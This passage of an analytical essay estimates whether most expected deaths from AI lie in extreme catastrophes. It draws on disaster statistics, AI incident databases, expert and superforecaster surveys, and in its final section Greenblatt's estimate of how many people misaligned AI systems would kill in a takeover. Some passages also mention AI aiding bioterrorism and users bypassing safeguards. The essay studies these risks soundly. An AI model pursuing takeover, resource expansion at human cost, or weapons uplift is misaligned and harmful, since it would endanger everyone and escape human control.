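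The power law is also in doubt. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that distributions without a fat tail could explain them equally well. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reports that death tolls simulated from a truncated lognormal distribution had statistics indistinguishable from those of the real epidemics. A lognormal can put most of the expected deaths in the extreme tail or almost none, so the data do not settle whether the worst epidemics account for most expected deaths.

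*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) had earlier applied the method to 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The expected toll was at least 1.5 times the sample average. The deadliest conflict relative to population, the Three Kingdoms wars in China, killed an estimated 19% of humanity, but over most of a century. Estimates for such distant events are unreliable. Historians commonly attribute 13 million deaths to the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, but Cirillo and Taleb think the true figure could be a tenth of that.

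They also found no trend in the frequency of large wars over the past 500 years, which challenges the idea that a "long peace" began in 1945. But *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists studies that detect a change around 1950 or 1965. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), researchers can reach opposite conclusions by choosing different kinds of conflict or different measures of change. If war has become less dangerous, the present risk is lower than the older records suggest.

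### Does the tail fall away before extinction?

Vasco Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* makes the main statistical case against extrapolating the low exponents for war. It uses estimates of the share of humanity that conflict killed in each year from 1400 to 2000. Conflict killed at least 0.1% of the people alive in 22% of those years, which account for about 76% of all the conflict deaths when each year's deaths are measured as a share of world population. But no year reached 1%, and the exceedance curve (the fraction of years above each death rate) falls much more steeply above 0.1% than below it.

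Grilo fitted many curves to the data. The last column below multiplies each annual probability of extinction by 8 billion.

| Curve | Annual probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, fitted to the worst 48% of years | about 0.012% | about 1 million |
| Power law, fitted to years above about 0.1% | about 0.001% | about 80,000 |
| Power law, fitted to the worst 32 years | 9 in a trillion | 0.07 |
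| Generalised Pareto, fitted to the worst 10% of years | 0.035% | 2.8 million |
| Median of the many types of curve fitted to the worst 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile of those types | about 5% | about 400 million |

The same history can imply anything from no expected deaths to hundreds of millions a year, depending on the curve fitted to it. Grilo rejects a 5% annual probability of extinction because humanity would almost certainly not have survived from 1400 to 2000 at that rate. He gives most weight to the worst years, because they are closest to extinction, and concludes that the probability is astronomically low.

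That conclusion is weaker than the number of data points suggests. The highest values come from the first half of the seventeenth century, and Grilo attributes them to the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). Many of the worst 32 years may therefore belong to one war rather than being independent observations. Which years rank as the worst also depends on a correction for missing records, which multiplies the recorded deaths of 1630 by about 12. Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, supplied the correction and stressed that it was little better than a guess. Without it, the worst years fall in the two world wars.

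Grilo attributes the steep fall to the limit on how many people can die, but that limit hardly affects tolls below 1% of humanity. Splitting wars into years is a more likely cause. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, but no single year of it killed as much as 1%.

The same method gave a different answer for disease. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* covers 1500 to 2023. Years in which epidemics killed at least 0.1% of humanity account for 94% of the epidemic deaths in that period, and years in which they killed more than 1% account for half. Unlike the tail for conflict, the tail for disease does not fall steadily. Several power laws give an annual extinction probability between about 0.02% and 0.08%, depending on where the fit starts. A fit to only the two worst years gives practically zero, but Grilo considers two points too few to rely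 on.

Those two years are 1519 and 1520, when epidemics killed more than 10% of humanity by Grilo's estimate. The estimate uses the correction for missing war records, which multiplies the recorded deaths of 1520 by about 16. Many of the victims lived in the Americas, and one reader suggested that they died of Old World diseases new to them. If so, the figures exaggerate today's natural risk, because no large population is still isolated from other populations' diseases. The same reader pointed out that the analysis omits engineered pandemics, which could make the future worse than the past. Another reader found that a power law with a cutoff fitted the data well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme events.

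Combining different kinds of disaster gives an intermediate result. Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour contain 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about two a century. Above that size, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed. This is Zipf's law, a power law with α = 1, and it implies a disaster that kills 10% of humanity about once in 500 years. The law also predicts 20 disasters a century that kill at least 0.1%, but the lists contain only about eight. Historians may have missed some smaller disasters, or the true curve may be closer to a lognormal.

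If Zipf's law held all the way to a hard ceiling, these frequencies would put about half of the expected deaths from disasters that kill at least 0.1% of humanity in the extreme tail, and about 15% in extinction. The wide claim would then be close to the borderline, and the narrow claim would be false. However, about half of these expected deaths come from extending the law to disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity, and the lists contain almost no disasters that large to test it against.

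As of 2026, the evidence on whether disasters follow power laws is mixed. The sizes of Californian earthquakes fit one throughout the recorded range, those of tropical cyclones fit one only up to a point, and those of wildfires fit a truncated lognormal better. A fitted power law can be a useful guide to disasters slightly larger than those on record, but it is a poor guide to disasters thousands of times larger.

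### Disasters larger than the trend

Extreme events can also be more common than smaller events suggest. Sornette calls such outliers dragon-kings, and they are a reason not to rule out extinction by extrapolating a steep curve. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) gives an example from finance, where the largest stock market falls are 10 to 100 times as frequent as the pattern of ordinary falls would predict.

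Nuclear power is a closer comparison with AI, because its operators try to prevent accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) fitted an exponent of 0.61 to the financial damage from nuclear accidents and then tested whether the three largest, at Fukushima, Chernobyl and Tsuruga, were too big for that curve. The p-values were around 0.1, which is weak evidence that they were, because accidents this extreme would occur about one time in ten even if the curve were correct. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also found outliers in the amounts of radiation released, and concluded that the largest accidents are dragon-kings. These results are for financial damage and radiation rather than deaths.

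*Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* reports that researchers still dispute whether earthquakes include dragon-kings, even though they have far more data on earthquakes. Grilo answers that the unobserved part of a tail could be flatter or steeper than a power law, so a power law is a reasonable compromise. That is a fair starting point, but it cannot justify a probability as low as 9 in a trillion. Even a one in a million chance that the curve flattens enough to produce a 1% annual risk would contribute 1 in 100 million, about a thousand times as much.

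### Does this history apply to AI?

The record of past disasters applies best where AI would kill people through a familiar hazard. If AI helped someone release a pathogen or made a war more likely, the death tolls of past pandemics and wars would be a reasonable first guide to how many people would die. Those figures would still need adjusting, because a designed pathogen could be deadlier than a natural one and AI might also speed up the search for vaccines.

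A takeover by misaligned AI has no precedent in any of these datasets. Grilo argues that only extraordinary evidence would justify an estimate far from the historical rate, and notes that weapons improved greatly between 1400 and 2000 without producing a heavier tail. But people controlled those weapons, and people who fight wars usually want someone on their own side to survive. Grilo's argument therefore applies better to AI used as a weapon than to AI that acts against everyone.

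Epidemics and wars have killed far more people than industrial accidents. Pathogens copy themselves, and armies coordinate large numbers of people. AI systems can do both, so epidemics and wars are more relevant to them than industrial accidents are. This resemblance is a reason to take very large death tolls seriously, but it isn't enough to estimate the exponent, which determines how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its death toll rises.

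### Deaths attributed to AI so far

No government agency, international watchdog or industry group keeps a public database of deaths attributable to AI, according to the Milwaukee Independent. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three general incident databases for fatal cases. The largest group was well over 30 crashes of autonomous or partly autonomous cars, mostly Teslas, although it was often unclear whether Autopilot was on. About 15 incidents involved military systems, and in almost all of them a person decided to attack. In two cases people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had driven someone to suicide.

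*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists additions to the AI Incident Database, including allegations that ChatGPT helped plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. It also lists a US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor attributes more than 160 civilian deaths in Iran, apparently from the same strike, to an AI targeting error. The strike would count as a mid-scale AI disaster if AI was responsible, but AI's role is disputed.

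The total number of deaths from AI could change enormously depending on which deaths are attributed to it. Tuovinen mentions the Israeli military's use of AI to identify targets in Gaza, and finds it difficult to say how much of the controversy over civilian casualties there concerns AI. Even a small share of those deaths could outnumber all the deaths from AI-related car crashes and suicides combined.

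Incident counts are easier to find than death tolls. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a rise from 149 recorded incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Most of these incidents kill nobody. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system, but so many incidents go unreported that even a generous count is probably a lower bound. Atherton warns that clusters of incidents partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, the database gained many entries from Kosovo after Atherton began searching local news there.

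Some databases do rate severity, but their ratings don't show how heavy the tail is. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses MIT's incident tracker, which rates ten kinds of harm from 1 to 5. These ratings only rank severity, so a 5 is worse than a 4 but could be twice as bad or a million times as bad.

The record of fatal AI incidents so far counts against a power law with α = 0.41 that starts at a single death. Under that power law, about one in five fatal incidents would kill at least 50 people, and the actual share is nowhere near that high. Most known incidents killed one person or a few, as one would expect of car crashes and suicides.

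We can learn much less from the record about larger disasters. Suppose that AI disasters killing at least 50 people followed a power law with α = 0.41. Only about one in 900 would kill at least a tenth of humanity, but those disasters would account for 90% of the expected deaths. After 100 disasters, there would still be an 89% chance that none had been that large. The record so far contains perhaps one AI disaster with more than 50 deaths.

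Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each year, that would add 800,000 expected deaths a year, yet ten years without extinction would still be 99.9% likely. With 95% confidence, ten such years rule out only annual probabilities above about 26%. This calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, but AI systems were far less capable ten years ago than they are today.

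### Estimating losses without a history

Insurers have to set prices before they have much experience of AI losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that recorded incidents involving the most advanced AI systems roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. The worst incidents became more serious over a similar period, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Expected losses can therefore rise even while the incident rate falls. Trout and colleagues add that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so loss data quickly go out of date.

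*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) assigns losses to imagined scenarios in which AI agents fail, because no systematic history of insurance claims exists. Early insurers of cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics did the same. The paper uses records from related fields to check whether the assumed losses are plausible, but not to estimate how often the failures will happen. Calculating expected deaths also requires that frequency, which is harder to estimate than the losses.

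*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate both. It divides possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. Analysts who study only the first group assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, a mistake Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

In their proposal, one team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the loss it would cause. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Each new scenario moves a possible catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one, so the total includes its expected loss.

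Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst loses by skipping this process. If an imagined catastrophe happens at an average rate of λ times a year with an average loss of m, and the analyst would have allowed for it anyway with probability π, the expected loss is too low by

(1 − π)·λ·m

on average. Suppose a scenario has an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 and would kill 10 million people, which makes 1,000 expected deaths a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of allowing for it would miss 800 of them on average.

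This formula uses the underwriters' estimates as the standard of accuracy, so it cannot show that they are right. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories may lead people to exaggerate, and they keep the two groups separate so that the underwriters can judge a vivid scenario to be almost impossible. However, when they add errors to the estimated losses, they assume that the errors average out to zero, and there is little reason to expect that for extinction. The underwriters could all be too anxious or all too complacent, and they would never receive insurance claims that let them correct their estimates.

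Insurance prices will not fill the gap either, because even a mature insurance market would price mid-scale disasters and leave out most of the extreme tail. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that a premium large enough to cover the worst failure of a widely used AI model would be more than policyholders would pay. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above $50 billion, and note that no institution can insure against extinction.

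## What do forecasts for AI imply about where the expected deaths lie?

Past disasters and insurance prices leave the severity distribution for AI largely unknown, so estimates rest mainly on the judgement of people who study the subject. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of forecasting world events) and members of the public about disasters at both limits of the mid-scale range, 50 deaths and 10% of humanity. Their answers give two rough points on an exceedance curve.

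The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035.

The forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period depended on the pace of AI progress. The median expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The figure was 1% if progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds that the experts' forecast was 2% with no assumption about the pace of progress.

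### A line between two forecasts

A power law makes the exceedance curve a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and two points fix the slope of a line. The tail exponent is

α = ln(P₁/P₂) / ln(s₂/s₁)

where P₁ is the probability of at least s₁ deaths and P₂ is the probability of at least s₂. Suppose for now that the 62% refers only to events with at least 50 deaths. The larger threshold is 800 million deaths, which is 16 million times as many. With rapid progress, the probability falls from 62% to 5% over that range, so α = ln(12.4)/ln(16,000,000), or about 0.15.

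The table gives the same calculation for all three expert forecasts. The institute published only the probabilities in the second column; the other figures follow from them.

| Pace of AI progress | Chance that over 10% of humanity dies by 2050 | Exponent α | Expected deaths from the extreme tail, at least | Expected deaths from mid-scale disasters | Extreme tail's share, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
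| Slow | 1% | 0.25 | 8 million | 2.6 million | 75% |
| No assumption | 2% | 0.21 | 16 million | 4.2 million | 79% |
| Rapid | 5% | 0.15 | 40 million | 7.2 million | 85% |

The fourth column assumes that every catastrophe in the extreme tail kills exactly 800 million people, the smallest number that qualifies. Any higher toll would increase the tail's share. The wide claim, that the extreme tail accounts for most expected deaths, therefore holds in all three rows, however many of these catastrophes end in extinction.

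All three exponents are lower than any that Hanson collected for past disasters, the lowest of which was 0.26, for whooping cough and measles. The experts may not have had a power law in mind. Someone who expects several modest accidents and, separately, a small chance of losing control of AI would give similar answers, and two points aren't enough to distinguish a distribution with a second peak from a power law with a very low exponent.

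The forecasts would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for smaller disasters to account for most of the expected deaths on a line like this. When α is 1, every tenfold band of death tolls contributes equally, and a line that starts at 62% falls to about 1 in 26 million at 800 million deaths. The wide claim would fail at a lower α, about 0.8, where the probability at 800 million deaths is roughly one in a million. That is still almost 10,000 times lower than the experts' forecast for slow progress.

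### Weaknesses in the two points

The first probability is too high for a count of deaths, because an event that did $100 billion in damage and killed nobody would qualify. The overstatement could be large, since the causes forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which could both be very expensive without killing 50 people. But correcting for this strengthens the wide claim. If only half of the 62% involved 50 deaths or more, the exponent for slow progress would fall from 0.25 to 0.21, and mid-scale disasters would contribute about 2.1 million expected deaths instead of 2.6 million.

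Counting only whether such an event happens can underestimate the deaths, because the 62% is the chance of at least one event and there could be many. But even a thousand disasters that killed 1,000 people each would add a million deaths, an eighth of the smallest figure for the extreme tail.

The 1% and 5% forecasts depend on assumptions about AI progress and the 62% does not, so pairing them is also inconsistent. Rapid progress probably brings more small disasters as well as more large ones. The middle row of the table avoids this problem and is the most useful for someone who doesn't know which scenario to expect, since the experts did not think either extreme was the most likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel in 2025, reports that they gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%. After a reader objected, the institute agreed to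 clarify that these were the chances of each scenario being the best match for reality, not of it coming true exactly.

Using medians is a more serious problem. Expected deaths are proportional to probability, so someone who trusted every expert equally should use the mean of their probabilities instead of the median. Suppose three experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, 2% and 20%. The median is 2%, which implies at least 16 million expected deaths, but the mean is 7.3%, which implies at least 59 million.

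Gaps of this size between the mean and the median do occur. AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was. The median answer was 5%, but Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the mean was 16.2% and that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from zero to 70%. The institute's medians may therefore understate how much the extreme tail contributes to the panel's pooled view. But a mean depends heavily on the highest answers, so someone who thinks those answers are badly mistaken has a reason to prefer the median.

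AI models give forecasts in the same range. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a dashboard that shows four leading models' forecasts for various disasters. In September 2026, their median estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 was 6%, and individual estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute uses these forecasts because a model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July.

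This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dashboard models' forecasts may partly reflect human ones. When Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, the median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than the researchers' did. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. Even the lowest forecast from the dashboard models, 1.5%, implies at least 12 million expected deaths from the extreme tail.

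### Could the middle of the curve bulge?

The most important assumption in the calculation is the straight line. An exceedance curve can never rise as the death toll grows, so with slow progress it must lie between 62% and 1% for every toll from 50 to 800 million. If nearly all mid-scale disasters killed just under 800 million people, they would contribute almost 490 million expected deaths. The extreme tail could contribute at most 80 million, even if every catastrophe in it killed everyone. So the two forecasts alone don't prove the wide claim, which could fail if large mid-scale disasters are much more likely than the line implies.

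A moderate bulge above the line isn't enough to make mid-scale disasters outweigh the extreme tail. On the line, the chance of a disaster with at least 10 million deaths by 2050 is about 3% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A separate 30% chance of a disaster that kills exactly 10 million would add 3 million expected deaths, bringing the mid-scale total to 5.6 million with slow progress and 10.2 million with rapid progress. The extreme tail would still contribute at least 8 million and 40 million respectively.

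A higher probability of disasters closer to the top of the mid-scale range could change the result. An 8% chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people contributes 8 million expected deaths, as much as the minimum for the extreme tail with slow progress. Matching the minimum with rapid progress would take a 40% chance. War is the obvious candidate for a disaster this large. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, which today would be 240 million people, and a 3.3% chance of an AI-driven war on that scale would also contribute 8 million expected deaths. But these comparisons use the lowest possible toll for the extreme tail. If the average catastrophe in the tail killed half of humanity, the tail would contribute 40 million expected deaths with slow progress, and the chance of such a war would have to be about 17% to match it.

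Some forecasters do expect a bulge. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, published its members' comments on the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths within ten years. One member put the chance of superintelligence in that period at 40%, the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives, and the chance at 20% if it doesn't. Together these imply

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

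Interpolating between the 2026 forecasts gives only about a 5% chance of a million deaths by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 14% if it is rapid.

Not all of that 40% belongs in the middle of the curve, because the forecaster included AI takeovers, some of which might kill billions, along with misuse and wars fought with AI. Of the 40 percentage points, 12 cover events that don't involve superintelligence, which are more likely to be mid-scale. Those events would need to kill about 67 million people on average to contribute 8 million expected deaths. Another member wavered between 0.2% and 20%. That range is too wide to establish a bulge, and the high figure depends on counting wars that might have happened without AI.

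Prediction markets on the question are even less useful. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, collected several from Manifold. Traders gave a 55% chance that AI would kill at least 1,000 people and a 56% chance that it would kill at least 10,000. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, so the nearly equal prices are as likely to reflect carelessness as a belief that very few disasters would fall between those two sizes.

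### What an AI-assisted epidemic would add

Researchers have studied the risk of people using AI to cause an epidemic more carefully than most other mid-scale risks. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it when tested in April 2025.

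If the extra 1.2 percentage points applied every year from 2027 to 2050, AI would add 0.29 such epidemics on average. Each would have to kill about 28 million people for them to contribute 8 million expected deaths in total. Assuming a constant risk is crude, since both AI and the defences against it will change. The experts put the annual risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at only 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders.

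Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, went further and estimated deaths, though only from epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. Righetti expects such attacks to kill about 2,000 people a year on average if AI gives the attackers no additional help. This rises to 14,000 if AI passes certain capability thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, and to 50,000 in the most dangerous scenario. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median was 8,000 for the scenario in which Righetti estimated 14,000.

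An additional 12,000 expected deaths a year comes to about 290,000 over 24 years. The most dangerous scenario adds 1.2 million. Both are far below the 8 million to 40 million expected deaths that the experts' forecasts imply for the extreme tail. However, Righetti leaves out attacks by states and larger groups.

The top of Righetti's 90% range for the most dangerous scenario is 984,000 deaths a year, or nearly 24 million over 24 years. That exceeds the minimum contribution of the extreme tail unless AI progresses rapidly. But if the scenario were that deadly, it would also make an epidemic that killed more than 10% of humanity more likely, so a higher estimate for mid-scale epidemics implies a higher one for the extreme tail.

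### A survey that cannot be turned into deaths

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study to compare AI risks, seems at first to show a very large bulge. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they considered each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack and weapons design.

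In this study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the loss of democracy. The experts gave one probability for the whole category, so nobody can tell from their answers how many deaths they had in mind. Someone thinking of a very expensive cyberattack and someone thinking of a pandemic could both answer 20%.

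Even if the category covered only deaths, it would be too broad to show where the expected deaths lie, because it has no upper limit. A 21.5% chance of one million deaths contributes 215,000 expected deaths, while a 21.5% chance of 8 billion contributes about 1.7 billion. The expected deaths would lie in the middle of the distribution in the first case and at the top in the second.

The 24 probabilities also can't be added up, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. They also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths instead of one million.

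Other surveys have the same problem to different degrees. The Delphi study equates a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 a death. One threshold on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard equates 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million a death. The institute's panel question equates 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion a death. The same large financial loss could therefore count as a minor disaster on one scale and a catastrophe on another. Separate questions about 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths, with no dollar alternative, would show much more directly whether the curve bulges in the middle.

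### Would a catastrophe leave survivors?

The highest threshold in the 2026 panel's questions was the death of 10% of humanity, so its forecasts can't test the narrow claim that most expected deaths come from extinction alone. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about both catastrophe and extinction. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, and Rose Hadshar later wrote up its results on AI with the institute. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

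By 2100, the median superforecaster gave 2.13% to an AI catastrophe and 0.38% to extinction, which leaves 1.75% for catastrophes with survivors. Extinction contributes more expected deaths only if these other catastrophes kill, on average, less than

0.38/1.75 = 22%

of the population. For the AI experts, who gave 12% and 3%, the limit is 33%. The table applies the same calculation to the earlier dates.

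| Forecasters in 2022 | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Average share killed at which catastrophes with survivors match extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 6% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 28% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 33% |

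A catastrophe by definition kills more than 10% of humanity, so the narrow claim fails wherever the last column is below 10%. It fails on both groups' forecasts for 2030 and on the superforecasters' forecast for 2050. In the other three rows the narrow claim could be true, but only if catastrophes with survivors usually kill a fairly small part of humanity. Including deaths from mid-scale disasters would make that condition even harder to meet.

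The average toll is probably higher than these limits when some people are much harder to kill than others. With Hanson's soft ceiling and an exponent of 0.25, disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity kill about 60% on average. Extinction would then account for about 27% of the expected deaths in the superforecasters' extreme tail for 2100 and about 36% in the experts' tail.

An older forecast from the site Metaculus suggests much higher tolls. A question page posted by Tamay lists a 65% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, reduces the population by 95% or more. Catastrophes that severe would then account for at least 65% of the expected deaths from the extreme tail. The forecast supports the view that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, but it doesn't show that one would cause extinction, since a 95% reduction would leave 400 million of the world's 8 billion people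 alive.

The forecasts least favourable to the narrow claim came from the tournament participants who best predicted other people's forecasts. The organisers scored this skill to reward careful forecasts about dates many decades away. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave catastrophe by 2100 a 1.82% chance and extinction a 0.088% chance, and the top fifth of experts gave 3% and 0.24%. The limits are then 5% and 9%, so the narrow claim fails for both groups. But the groups had only 16 and 5 members, and nobody knows whether people who predict others' opinions well also predict distant events well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters may have done well on this measure because they are a small community whose members have often discussed such questions with one another.

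All these forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, it found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress. Underestimating progress probably made their forecasts of catastrophe too low. Among the superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. In the survey, their median was 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. If that assumption would have raised their forecast for lesser catastrophes by a smaller factor, the faster progress since 2022 also strengthens the case for the narrow claim.

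### Sceptics and worried experts

In a 2023 follow-up, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the two groups read the same background material and debated online. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

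An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The participants also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 1% among sceptics and 32% among concerned participants.

The sceptics' 1% implies at least 48 million expected deaths, so even their forecasts support the wide claim unless mid-scale disasters contribute more than that. AI's part would be smaller if some of the 1% was for other causes, such as nuclear war. The narrow claim fails on the sceptics' figures. Their 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe contributes at most 9.6 million expected deaths, even if every such catastrophe killed everyone. The remaining 0.88%, which covers other outcomes that kill at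 least 60% of humanity, contributes at least 42 million.

For the concerned group, existential catastrophe contributes up to 1.6 billion expected deaths, and the remaining 12% contributes between 580 million and 960 million. The narrow claim would therefore hold for them if nearly everyone died in the existential catastrophes they had in mind, but it might not if many of those were economic collapses that large numbers of people survived. Both calculations assume that every existential catastrophe would also kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, which a slow collapse might not do.

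The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the gap wasn't a simple misunderstanding. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the groups' main disagreements was over whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had been divided on the same point. Some argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others answered that an AI might use up the resources people need to live, or make the environment unsurvivable, without trying to find anyone.

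## How many people would die if AI systems took power?

Whether an advanced AI could kill everyone matters most in an AI takeover. In a takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, whether or not anyone dies. The expected deaths depend on the probability of a takeover and the average share of humanity it would kill. The narrow claim, that most expected deaths come from extinction alone, also depends on how likely a takeover is to kill everyone.

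### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about 50% of people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. The estimate covers deaths from industrial expansion, the takeover itself and active hostility.

Industrial expansion contributes the most to expected deaths. AI systems in full control might build so much so fast that they boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Unless they had some reason to keep people alive, everyone would die as a side effect.

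Greenblatt thinks even a very small reason to spare people could be enough, because sparing them would take relatively few resources. Protecting them would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AIs that expected to use the resources of many galaxies would lose well under a billionth of the total to the delay. The AIs might still wreck the Earth's surface and keep people in shelters.

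The AIs might have such a reason because they cared slightly about people, or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation they met later, gave them something in return for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt also includes "acausal trade", in which two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts the other will do the same.

Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at about 85%, and the chance that it wouldn't be enough at about 20%. It would fail if the AIs were so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to them. It would also fail if rival AIs were racing to expand, and any that stopped to protect people lost a large share of the resources to the others. Or the AIs might never get round to it, since human organisations rarely act on tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their other work. The chance that a small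 motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. Two further possibilities improve the odds a little: the AIs might care about people a great deal, or they might not want to expand quickly. The result is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The average toll from this cause is about 30% of humanity, and half of that comes from extinction.

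A small motive would do much less to prevent deaths in the takeover itself. AIs that weren't yet dominant might kill people to improve their chances of winning, and failed takeover attempts could kill many people too. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Active hostility, perhaps from strange preferences about humans that the AIs acquired in training, adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

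Greenblatt doesn't show exactly how these figures combine, but treating the causes as independent comes close to the published totals. The chance of avoiding extinction from all of them is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 78%, which leaves 22% for extinction. Greenblatt gives about 25%, and expects about 35% of people to die when humanity survives. The average toll is then

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% = 51%

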